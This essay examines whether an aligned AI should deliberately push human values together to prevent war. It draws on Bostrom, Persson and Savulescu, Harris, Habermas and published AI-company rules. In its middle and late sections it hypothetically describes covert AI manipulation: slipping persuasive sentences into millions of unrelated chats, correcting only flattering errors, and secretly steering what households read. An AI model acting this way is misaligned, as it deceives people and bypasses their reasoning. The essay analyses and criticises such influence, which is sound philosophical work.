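# Should an aligned AI try to bring human values closer together to prevent conflict?

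## What the question asks

An aligned AI is, loosely speaking, one that does what people want it to do, or what is good for them. But people want different things, and some of their disagreements over religion, land and justice end in violence. An advanced AI that worked in humanity's interest and could influence what people believe and care about might prevent some of this violence by bringing human values closer together. Whether it should try is partly a question for moral and political philosophy, but it also depends on evidence about why people fight and how far AI can change their minds.

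Suppose two neighbouring communities claim the same hill. Each has a shrine there, each regards the other's shrine as an intrusion, and people have died in clashes on the road up. Their councils consult the same AI adviser. The adviser could tell them what the land registers and excavations show. It could propose a settlement, such as separate hours of prayer and a jointly run police post. It could try to calm the hostility, perhaps by correcting each side's exaggerated idea of the other's plans. Or it could try to change what the communities care about, so that a generation from now the hill means less to one of them, or both revere it in the same way.

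The question is only about attempts to change what people care about. *Value convergence* is a narrowing of value differences across a population, whether caused by trade, migration, conquest, argument or anything else. *Deliberate convergence* is value convergence that someone, here an AI, tries to bring about.

Mediators already use AI in conflicts like the one over the hill, to look for agreement that the sides already have. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise they ran from April to July 2024 with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian civil society peacebuilders. The participants wrote short anonymous statements and voted on one another's. An algorithm picked out the statements with support on every side, a language model condensed them into joint statements, and the participants voted again. One of the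 ranking rules scored each statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group, so a statement accepted by 95% of one group and 40% of another would have scored 40%. The final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders, won at least 84% agreement on each side. Since the participants already worked for peace, this figure is weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians at large. The team adopted impartiality as a governing principle and did not plan to change anyone's values.

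### Two senses of "aligned"

Kirill Dmitriev, Vladimir Putin's special envoy, has described a more partisan use of AI. *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, reports that he told a Moscow conference in November 2026 that he uses AI to analyse drafts of a peace agreement with Ukraine. He said one can ask the system how to make the agreement reflect the Russian position more fully and how to argue Russia's concerns better.

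If the system does this well, it is aligned in one common sense, because it serves its user's intentions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI might be aligned with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and moral values. The contrast that matters most for this question is between an AI that serves a user's intentions and one that serves the interests of humanity.

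An AI that serves a user's intentions has no reason of its own to bring anybody's values closer together. If Dmitriev's system secretly tried to change his commitments for the sake of peace, he could fairly call it misaligned. He could ask it to try to change Ukrainian values instead, but he would then be using AI as a new tool for propaganda, in pursuit of his own aim.

An AI that serves humanity's interests, by contrast, has a standing reason to prevent war, whether or not anyone has asked it to. The components of human well-being that Gabriel lists include physical health and security, shelter, education, social relationships and autonomy, and war destroys most of these on both sides. If differences in values help to cause wars, the AI would have to consider narrowing them as one way to prevent war.

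Even if preventing conflict would benefit everyone, bringing people's values closer together might not be a permissible way to do it. Autonomy is on the same list as security. Gabriel also points out that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person to avert violence, even if the whole society would gain, and that it would then be wrong for an AI to do so.

Another difficulty arises if "aligned" means acting on people's own values or preferences, because an AI that also shapes those values can change the standard it is supposed to meet. Gabriel, following the economist Amartya Sen, observes that people who have known little but misfortune may come to accept it and want less than they are due. An adviser that taught one community to stop caring about the hill could then truthfully report that everybody had what they wanted.

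*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers another standard: AI systems should follow norms that suit their social role, and everyone with a stake should help negotiate those norms. Applying this standard means asking whether the role of mediator, or of general-purpose assistant, includes changing what the parties value. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people could endorse despite wide variation in their moral beliefs. Because his approach takes that variation as given, it does not by itself settle whether an AI should try to reduce it.

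### Disagreement about facts and about values

Much of what divides the two communities may have nothing to do with values. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot all be true and at least one of them wants to bring the beliefs into line. They disagree in attitude when their desires, plans or feelings cannot all be satisfied and someone wants to coordinate them. In one of Stevenson's examples, a mother does not want her son to play football because she worries about the danger. He agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway, so more statistics on injuries may not help end the argument.

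Most serious disputes involve both. In another of Stevenson's cases, a union wants higher wages and the company does not, but they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company earns. Which community built on the hill first is a question for archaeologists, but no excavation will settle whether building first gives a community a right to the place.

A *value disagreement*, then, is a disagreement about what is worth pursuing or permitting that would remain even if the parties agreed on all the non-moral facts, such as dates, numbers and consequences. The definition is limited to non-moral facts because some philosophers think there are moral facts too, and people who also agreed on those would have no value disagreement left. Stevenson held that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Many philosophers reject that view, but the distinction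 between the two kinds of disagreement does not depend on it.

In practice, beliefs and attitudes are hard to separate because they affect each other. People often believe what they would like to be true, and employees who learn what their chief executive earns may start to disapprove of her. New information may therefore end a quarrel that seemed to be about values. A seemingly factual quarrel may also persist because one side needs its version of history. No two communities have ever agreed on all the facts, so nobody can directly observe how much they would still disagree about values if they did. Stevenson thought many disputes about values might survive any growth in scientific knowledge.

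### Shared aims and matching wants

Under Stevenson's definition, two people can disagree in attitude because they want the same thing. Immanuel Kant made the point with a joke in which Francis I of France pledges to want whatever his "brother," the Emperor Charles V, wants. Both rulers wanted Milan, and they fought over it for years in the sixteenth century. Kant was arguing that the universal desire for happiness could not serve as a moral law, because each person wants his own happiness and these separate wants are compatible only by accident.

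Two parties have a *shared aim* when they want the same state of the world, rather than each wanting the same thing for itself. If Francis and Charles had both wanted Charles to rule Milan, they would have had no reason to fight over it.

"Bringing values closer together" can mean two things with opposite effects on peace. The two communities might come to share the aim that pilgrims of both faiths can pray on the hill in safety. Or both might come to believe that the hill is the holiest place on earth and that their own people must hold it. Their values would then be more alike, but war would be more likely. Economists have a formal model of conflict that uses much the same contrast, between goods that only one side can hold and goods that both can enjoy. An AI that measured its success by how similar people's answers were could easily miss the difference, because bitter enemies would give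 identical answers if a questionnaire asked how important it is that "our community" controls the hill.

People with different aims don't have to conflict. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's long-term effects, gives an example in *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*. The page quotes its main author, Katja Grace, on one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Red cubes would satisfy both. They conflict only if one project might fail for lack of energy that the other is using.

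The page also gives a reason why advanced AI could make value differences matter more. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to the glory of God, and each might see the other's future as a catastrophe. This argument concerns what people might want in circumstances nobody has experienced, and AI Impacts also raises the opposing possibility that people would largely agree after enough reflection. Still, the argument suggests that the danger in a value disagreement depends on people's power and resources as well as on how far apart their values are.

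### Values, hostility and rules

People who want AI to "reduce polarization" or "find common ground" may want it to change people's values, lessen hostility, or get people to accept common rules. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Hostility is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side. Political scientists call hostility toward the other political camp *affective polarization* and distinguish it from disagreement with that camp's policies. The two communities could hate each other while holding nearly the same values, as neighbouring branches of one faith sometimes have, or they could stay on good terms while each is convinced that the other worships in error. If an AI persuaded both sides that their neighbours were not planning a massacre, it would lower hostility by correcting a belief, and both could still value the hill as much as before.

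Rules for living together are terms that people can accept for different reasons. One community might agree to separate prayer hours because its scripture commands hospitality, and the other because it wants the killing to end. The joint statements that Konya and colleagues collected are mostly of this kind. Participants endorsed common demands without having to show that they shared a view of history or religion. Rules and values overlap somewhat, since a willingness to live under fair rules with people one thinks are wrong is itself a value, and some people lack it. Still, an AI might encourage that willingness without trying to change a person's other values. Evidence that an AI can lower hostility or broker terms does not show that it can, or should, change people's values.

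### Agreement as an aim and as a side effect

An AI adviser may bring people's values closer together without trying to. If it answers questions honestly, some of its users will learn things that change what they care about, and if many of them learn the same things, their values may converge.

The difference shows when the truth is divisive. Suppose the adviser finds a document proving that one community drove the other off the hill two centuries ago, and a member of the expelled community asks what happened. An adviser that aims to inform would answer, taking care about how and when, while one that aims for agreement has a reason to leave the document out. The two might behave alike for years if the evidence happened to bring people together, and someone who saw only those years could not tell which kind of adviser the communities had.

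### The means, from evidence to altered motives

How an AI tries to bring human values closer together matters at least as much as whether it does. The available methods can be roughly ranked by intrusiveness, which depends on how much room they leave a person to notice the influence, think about it and reject it.

The mildest method is to supply evidence. The adviser reports what the excavation found and leaves the councils to draw their own conclusions. Open argument goes further, because the adviser makes a case, for instance that a god worth worshipping would not want bloodshed on the road to his shrine. The listener knows that the adviser is trying to persuade and can argue back.

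Selective framing can persuade people through word choice and emphasis even when every statement is true. Stevenson studied one form of it, which he called persuasive definition, where a speaker changes what a word refers to but keeps its emotional force. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone insists that "culture" in its true sense means imaginative sensitivity, so that an unschooled friend counts as cultured. An adviser could do the same with "guardianship" by telling both communities that a true guardian of the hill keeps it open to everyone. Stevenson considered such techniques nonrational but not always bad, and he thought they played a large part in moral reform.

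With covert influence, people don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them. The adviser might slip its message into recipes and homework help, or decide which news each household sees. On one view, shaping children's education is even more intrusive, because children have few settled values against which to test what they learn. That ranking is debatable, since every society teaches its children values, and parents can contest an openly published curriculum more easily than a hidden campaign. But a single AI writing the schoolbooks for both communities would be new.

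The most extreme method is to alter a person's motives directly, through drugs, brain stimulation or some technology that does not yet exist. The person comes to want something else without being given any reason to.

A less intrusive method can have a larger effect than a more intrusive one. For example, a very able AI that argued openly with millions of people every day might change their values more than a clumsy secret campaign would. The order also doesn't show where legitimate influence becomes *manipulation*, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Philosophers dispute where that boundary lies.

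### Four answers

Some think an aligned AI should deliberately bring people's values closer together to prevent wars over irreconcilable aims. Others would accept convergence only as a by-product of deliberation, in which people exchange reasons and are free to reject them. A third view is that lasting disagreement deserves protection, including from well-meaning AI systems. A fourth is that an AI should help people settle their conflicts through bargains, guarantees and institutions, and leave their values alone.

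## The case for deliberately bringing values closer

The clashes on the road to the hill kill a few people at a time, partly because nobody in either community has the means to kill many more. The case for deliberately bringing values closer begins with the prospect that someone will soon have those means. Technology is making mass destruction easier, and in a large population with varied motives, somebody will want to cause it. Police and a world government might fail to stop that person, or might do more harm than they prevent. This is a reason to consider changing what people want, and an AI that works in humanity's interest might do so more gently than the states and churches that have tried.

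### Cheap weapons and varied motives

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

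Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that the urn contains at least one, meaning that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

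The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

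He expects such people to exist because anyone picked at random has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. A large enough population will therefore contain some who do. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million wants this and would be undeterred by any punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide.

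Harm may also be inherently easier to cause than to prevent. As the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu point out in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get a chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and a killer needs to remove only one of them. Persson and Savulescu predicted that during this century perhaps millions of people would gain the power to destroy life on Earth, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

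Their critic John Harris had objected, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), that rescuers can be as quick as attackers. In 2009, for example, a passenger named Jasper Schuringa helped overpower a man who was trying to blow up a plane with 290 people on board. But Schuringa could save them only because someone else had put them in danger. The argument for changing motives requires only one kind of attack against which defence is too slow or too expensive, even if helping is sometimes as easy as harming.

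### Why policing may not be enough

Surveillance is the obvious way to deal with dangerous people. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", his deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts officers to anything suspicious. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

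It would also suit a despot who feared rebellion, or a majority that wanted to stamp out unpopular ways of living. It would do little to prevent war between states and might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and propagandizing their own people. A strong world government could forbid such wars, but one captured by a harmful ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Either system would take years to build, but the world might have only days between discovering a danger and suffering from it.

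Bostrom nevertheless concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance together could protect civilization against most black balls. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth the drawbacks. Anyone who thinks the drawbacks are too great has a reason to ask how much changing people's motives could achieve instead.

### How much a change in motives could achieve

Bostrom discusses this option under the name *preference modification*, and his answer depends on who would do the damage.

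Bostrom is pessimistic about cases where lone individuals could devastate civilization. If one person with an engineered virus can kill billions, reducing the number of people who want to from 8,000 to 80 may change nothing. Other weapons would need more users. With homemade nuclear bombs, for example, it might take a bomber in each of several hundred cities. Nobody knows in advance how powerful the weapon will be, so Bostrom suggests spreading one's guesses evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of dangerous people would then reduce the risk by something like 5% or 10%.

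A simple calculation gives a figure in this range. If the number of attackers needed is equally likely to lie between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on, then the risk is proportional to log *N*, where *N* is the number of people who would attack. Halving *N* reduces the risk by log 2 / log *N*, which for 8,000 people is 0.30/3.90, or about 8%. Even if 99% of the 8,000 gave up their plans, the risk would fall only by about half.

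Changing motives looks more promising when only a few states have the power to destroy. Suppose two nuclear powers could each wipe out the other's arsenal in a surprise attack, so that whoever struck first would survive. Fear alone might then start a war. Bostrom notes that this would be much less alarming if the two felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of two governments is hard, but easier than reaching almost every would-be mass murderer. Bostrom also suggests that if only specialists in certain laboratories could use a dangerous new technique at first, the laboratories could screen applicants more closely, though this would select people by their motives without changing anyone's.

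Ordinary people could also do the damage together. An action might save each person who takes it a small share of their yearly income, but devastate civilization if half the world takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2%, this would avert disaster only where the saving fell between those two figures. Better motives would hardly help against a pure accident, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the planet because of an error in the safety calculations.

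Bostrom thinks preference modification could be a "useful adjunct" to other measures, but would give very partial protection unless someone re-engineered human nature worldwide. In a note he adds that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and give more support to the institutions that could restrain the few dangerous people. Changing motives might therefore do more good among the peaceful majority than among the people who want to kill.

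### Moral enhancement and the God Machine

Persson and Savulescu put more weight on motives than Bostrom does. They want people to become more altruistic and more just, if necessary through drugs or genetic changes, which they call *moral bioenhancement*. Education teaches people what is right, they argue, but people must also want to do it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. They suspect this is why morality has improved so much less than technology since Confucius and Socrates. In a 2008 paper, they concluded that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective. In 2011, they admitted that the techniques they hoped for were not imminent.

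Sparrow objects in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that calling a drug's effects "moral enhancement" assumes a particular and contested account of what it is to act morally. He adds that alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana would also turn out to be able to make people more moral. An AI that tried to bring values closer together would face the same difficulty, because someone would have to decide which values people should converge on.

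Harris's main objection concerns freedom. He draws on Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall." Harris argues that there is a choice between knowing the good and doing it, and that a person who cannot choose wrongly shows no virtue in acting well. He also doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad emotions. It might also weaken someone's strong aversion to the torturer of a loved one, which would hardly make them a better person.

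Persson and Savulescu reply that strengthening people's moral motives would leave them as free as people who are already kind. Enhanced people would still act for reasons, and cruelty would be "impossible" for them only in the sense that it is impossible for decent people now.

Persson and Savulescu then went further with a thought experiment about the *God Machine*, a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and intervenes when somebody is about to commit murder, torture or rape. The would-be murderer changes his mind, or forgets the idea, without noticing the intervention. The machine does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and think that only preventing a greater evil can justify it.

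Persson and Savulescu defend the God Machine in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) with an example based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman has a device in her brain that would force her to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. She decides rightly on her own, so the device never acts. She seems to deserve as much praise as anyone else, even though she could not have decided otherwise. If so, the God Machine would leave the virtue of good people intact. It would take away everyone's ability to commit atrocities, but Persson and Savulescu think this ability is worth almost nothing compared with the suffering of the victims. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, DeGrazia also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, while Bronstein doubts that moral perfection would be worth such a loss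 of autonomy.

Harris answered in *Moral Blindness* (2016) that people can lose a freedom without noticing. If the authorities secretly cancel a man's passport, he is no longer free to travel, even if he never tries to. Harris also worries that a machine able to think for itself might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for future children to have neither. Persson and Savulescu had suggested that an elected assembly could review the machine's work. But they would also have the machine stop the assembly from ever changing the status of certain acts, so a mistake about those acts could be permanent.

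The passport example shows that a person can lose a freedom they don't use, but it doesn't show that the freedom to murder is worth keeping. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* makes the related complaint that Harris often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. His worry about the machine's judgment is harder to answer, because it would apply even if nobody valued the freedom to do grave wrong.

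Even if the God Machine were acceptable, it would not support the case for bringing values closer together. Persson and Savulescu concede that a device like the one in the woman's brain does not count as moral enhancement, since it does not improve her motives. The God Machine works like a very effective police force inside people's heads, so the two communities could disagree about the hill forever without anyone dying.

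Harris also points out that his opponents first looked for something that would *ensure* that nobody used weapons of mass destruction, and later spoke of *motivating* people to behave better. Better motivation might leave a few people who still wanted to kill, which is the problem Bostrom's estimate illustrates.

### Abundance and the end of mutual dependence

So far the argument has been about people with murderous aims. Advanced AI might also make the disagreements of ordinary people more dangerous.

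Much of today's politics is about means, such as how to create jobs or make housing cheaper. David Althaus, who co-wrote the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, argues that if AI made everyone rich, these quarrels might fade and leave people to argue about ultimate ends. Such arguments could divide even people who are much more alike than the utilitarian and the Christian. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think in similar ways and even belong to the same blogging communities, but given enough power, the classical utilitarians would pursue universal bliss and the negative utilitarians would pursue nothingness.

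There is some evidence that voters give more weight to values, relative to material interests, as their income rises. *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior* (Enke, Polborn and Wu, 2025) develops a theory of this effect and reports that, in two datasets on American politics, rich moral liberals were considerably more likely than poor moral conservatives to vote against their economic interests. But a rich person who votes for higher taxes on principle is not necessarily more willing to fight anyone. Althaus himself suspects that the bitterness of American politics may be due more to material insecurity than to wealth.

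Abundance might not end quarrels over resources either. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes someone who wants to collect galaxies like stamps, and who wants more as more become available. It also points out that billionaires give only a slightly larger share of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. In a world of such collectors, people would still fight because they wanted the same things for themselves, as Francis and Charles did over Milan.

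The other worry is that AI will end the mutual dependence that now makes people tolerate neighbours whose values they detest. Farmers need customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could supply everything a group needed, including its defence, the group would lose much less by breaking with its neighbours. One of the communities on the hill might no longer need the other's market, and its leaders might no longer have to persuade their own young men to fight.

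Bostrom describes a similar change in the position of rulers. A ruler who killed much of his own population today would wreck the economy and risk a revolt, but an AI police force could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the workers. Bostrom adds, however, that a ruler with such a police force could stay in power without killing anyone, and that an automated economy could keep everybody comfortable for a small share of national income. Likewise, a community that no longer needed its neighbours' trade would have less reason to covet their land or labour, and it might still fear retaliation. Ending mutual dependence would therefore remove one important reason for peace without by itself creating a reason for war.

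### Everyone's values, or a few murderous aims?

The argument from cheap weapons supports something much narrower than general convergence. It concerns people who want to do things that nearly everyone already condemns, and Bostrom limits his case for stronger policing to such acts. If the world's Catholics, Hindus and atheists came to agree about God and justice, the 8,000 would still have their plans unless they changed too. Some of the 8,000 may have ordinary values but false beliefs, like a man who poisons a reservoir because he thinks demons live in it.

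Reducing the other dangers does not require people to share values either. Two nuclear powers with the same religion and form of government would still have reason to fear a surprise attack if whoever struck second was sure to perish. They would need to trust each other. And the people who devastate civilization to save 1% of their income already have matching values, in that each of them wants the money. Greater generosity would help, but they could all become more generous without moving closer in religion or politics.

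Defenders of general convergence have a good statistical reply. Suppose that dangerous people are the far end of a bell curve that includes everyone, and that one person in a million lies beyond the danger point. If everyone moved slightly closer to the average, so that the standard deviation shrank by 10%, the number of people beyond that point would fall from 8,000 to about 500. On the earlier assumption about the number of attackers it takes, the risk would fall by about 30%. A small change in everyone could reduce the risk more than a programme that found and reformed half of the most dangerous people.

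But this works only if mass murderers hold more extreme versions of the values of people around them. The range of motives that Bostrom lists, from extortion to mental illness, makes that doubtful. The average also matters, since a population that converged on hatred of its neighbours would be more dangerous than before.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that far more than 8,000 people may have dangerous aims, so an AI may not be able to ignore the general population. The essay describes fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means, and it estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people hold fanatical views. This figure is very rough because it comes mostly from surveys about support for ideological violence, and it is much easier to tell an interviewer that violence is justified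 than to kill someone. Still, fanatical movements have killed many people, and an AI trying to defuse them would have to reach hundreds of millions.

Even then, the AI would not need to make people agree about what matters. The essay distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction and mentions Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but remained open to evidence and opposed violence. A fanatic could come to accept that he might be wrong, or that some acts are wrong even when done to the wicked, and still worship the same god. Some of his values would have changed, because willingness to live under common rules is itself a value, but most of his disagreement with his neighbours would remain.

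The arguments from abundance and lost dependence support general convergence better, because they apply even to people who are not murderous. If classical and negative utilitarians each controlled a self-sufficient army of machines, the difference between their aims would itself be a danger. But they might also agree to divide the universe, and Althaus expects people who are not fanatics to be open to such trades. Bringing their values closer would be necessary only if people willing to bargain still could not reach or keep a deal.

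### Could an AI do it gently?

States and churches have often used censorship and violence to make people agree. An AI could instead talk to each person separately, in that person's own language, and answer objections for as long as the person cared to raise them. An AI that two opposing communities both trusted could also help them become more peaceful together, whereas a community that did so alone might invite attack.

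People who would happily kill millions are among the least willing to discuss it patiently. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the most ardent fanatics as having no moral uncertainty even when they face widespread opposition. If people could easily refuse the AI's influence, many of the most dangerous would, and on Bostrom's assumptions even a small number of them would leave much of the risk in place. If they could not refuse it, the influence would have to be secret or coercive, and the AI could no longer claim to be gentler than an inquisitor. A gentle AI could do more to improve trust between governments or to persuade a peaceful majority to support better institutions.

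Some defenders of an AI that tries to bring human values closer together will say its critics apply a double standard. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers shape people's values every day, and nobody grows up without such influence. If a teacher may spend years teaching children not to hit each other, they argue, an AI should be allowed to teach adults not to go to war.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks it is always wrong to shape another person's values. Harris cannot consistently think so, because he recommends instilling habits of respect and altruism in children. But the reply does not show that every way of shaping values is acceptable. Parents and teachers disagree, so a child who hears one thing at home may hear the opposite at school, and may grow up to reject both. If one AI advised everybody and steered them all towards one view, people would have fewer chances to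 discover if it was mistaken. Many of them would also be adults, so the AI could ask their permission.

Education and deliberate convergence can also differ in purpose. Harris wants children to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions, which may or may not bring their opinions closer together. A teacher who helped the children of both communities imagine each other's grief would be educating them in this sense. If she then gave lower marks to those who still disagreed about the hill, she would be deliberately pushing them toward agreement.

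## The case for free deliberation, with agreement as a by-product

A teacher who helps the children of both communities imagine each other's grief can't know in advance what they will conclude about the hill. On the second view, an AI should accept the same uncertainty. It may supply evidence, explain each side's arguments to the other and point out contradictions. Any agreement that follows is good for peace, but if people still disagree, the AI has to accept that and may not use other means to change their minds.

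People who hold this view may fear war as much as anyone, but they think the value of an agreement depends on how people reached it.

### Habermas on understanding and influence

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worked out the best-known version of this idea in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding. Each makes claims that the others may challenge, and they coordinate their plans around what they all accept. In strategic action, a person tries to get others to do what he wants by threats, rewards or tricks. Strategic action can be open, as in haggling, or concealed, as in manipulation, where one person thinks the discussion is honest and the other knows it isn't.

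Habermas argued that anyone who speaks seriously claims that what he says is true, that it is right by norms the listener could accept, and that he means it. By speaking, he takes on a duty to answer if the listener questions any of these claims. Suppose a councillor tells the other community, "You should let our pilgrims through at dawn." They can ask whether the pilgrims do come at dawn, what gives the pilgrims a right to pass, and whether the councillor is after a permanent foothold on the hill.

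In an ideal discussion, everyone able to speak could take part, question or introduce any claim, and express any need, and nobody would be coerced. No actual discussion meets this standard, but Habermas argued that people already rely on something like it when they complain that a meeting was rigged.

Habermas also expected less agreement than this might suggest. He hoped for consensus on moral questions, which concern the rules that are equally good for everyone. He separated these from what he called ethical questions, which concern how a particular person or community should live. Answers to ethical questions depend on history and identity, so they may differ between communities. The two communities could agree that nobody may attack a pilgrim and still worship different gods. Where people have no common interest, Habermas allowed them to bargain under fair conditions. His theory therefore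 doesn't support an AI trying to get everyone to revere the same things.

### Why engineered agreement loses its authority

Suppose the communities declare the hill holy to them both, and then learn that the adviser spent two years adjusting what each household read. They would have little reason to feel bound by the declaration. As Habermas noted, people cannot regard something as their own agreement if they can see that someone else imposed it. The hard-liners on both sides would also have a new grievance.

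Engineered agreement is also poor evidence that people have agreed on something good. Suppose free discussion leads the communities to accept a sound settlement 60% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time. Their agreement then triples the odds that the settlement is sound. If an AI could get them to accept either kind 95% of the time, their agreement would not change the odds. An AI that engineers agreement loses one of its best ways of discovering its mistakes.

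Neither argument proves that an engineered peace would fail. Armies have often kept armistices they signed only because they were losing, and a lie that stops an imminent massacre may be justified. But that lie is meant to stop a particular act, and spending years secretly changing what two communities care about is much harder to excuse as an emergency measure.

### Four tests for legitimate influence

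Habermas's contrast suggests some tests for an AI that wants to influence people without manipulating them. One is whether it influences them through reasons they can assess. These reasons can be emotional. A photograph of a dead pilgrim, for example, shows people something true about the harm the clashes do, but showing it to them every morning until they give in adds no new information.

Influence should also still work if people know its methods and purpose. Advertising often passes this test, so the test is not enough. People must also be able to reject the conclusion or leave the conversation without losing much. If the adviser also allocated the villages' water, people would find its arguments hard to refuse, however politely it made them.

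Finally, the influence should not favour an outcome fixed in advance. The AI should be as ready to present evidence that divides people as evidence that unites them. This is the most debatable of the tests, because most people accept that lawyers, preachers and campaigners may argue openly for a conclusion they started with. But their listeners can hear somebody else. An adviser that both councils and most households consult is more like a judge or the chair of a meeting, so it is reasonable to hold it to a stricter standard. If people had many independent AI advisers, an openly partisan one might be no worse than a partisan newspaper.

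### Three cases

The first adviser tells one community that its neighbours are not planning a massacre. If this is true and the adviser shows its evidence, it gives people a reason to believe the claim, hides nothing and leaves them free to doubt it. But it may still favour an outcome, depending on how it handles unwelcome facts. Suppose the community has ten false beliefs about its neighbours, five too negative and five too positive, and the adviser corrects only the negative ones. Its statements are all true, but they leave people with too positive a picture, and people may leave themselves unprotected as a result. A legitimate adviser would choose which errors to correct by how much they matter, whether the correction makes the neighbours look better or worse.

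Suppose an AI adds a sentence in favour of sharing the hill to each of a million chats about recipes and homework. The sentence may give a good reason, and anyone can ignore it. But if it changes one mind in a hundred, it changes 10,000, which could decide a close referendum. Nobody could discover the campaign from their own conversation, and people cannot refuse to take part in something they don't know about. The campaign also has a fixed goal. It fails three of the tests but arguably passes the one about reasons, so giving people good reasons is not enough to make influence legitimate.

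A curriculum chosen by vote is harder to judge. The AI might draft a school course about the hill, which the councils publish and everyone votes on. Nothing is secret, and a later electorate can change the course. But a community with 60% of the voters can have its own version of history taught to everyone's children, who didn't vote and can't easily leave. The course could make up for some of this by presenting both histories, explaining how historians test them and grading pupils on their reasoning. If its purpose is to make the next generation share one view of the hill, it fails the last test however fair the vote was. Many people would answer that a community has a right to hand down its values, and the tests don't refute that.

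### The rules AI companies give their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish rules for how their models should behave, and these rules are close to the four tests.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". The constitution also forbids hidden agendas and counts selective emphasis as deception when Claude uses it to create a false impression. An adviser following these rules could not secretly steer a million chats, or correct people's errors only when doing so made them friendlier.

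Anthropic argues that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It therefore wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, encourage independent thinking and avoid "a homogenization of views". By default, Claude should discuss the arguments about contested political topics such as abortion without giving its own opinion. Claude should still say when something is false, and Anthropic condemns deliberately vague answers as epistemic cowardice.

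These honesty rules apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude can write a persuasive essay at a user's request without breaking them, and Anthropic's separate rules about harm determine whether it should. A ministry or a peace charity might therefore try to use Claude to bring people's values closer together, even though Claude should not start such a campaign itself.

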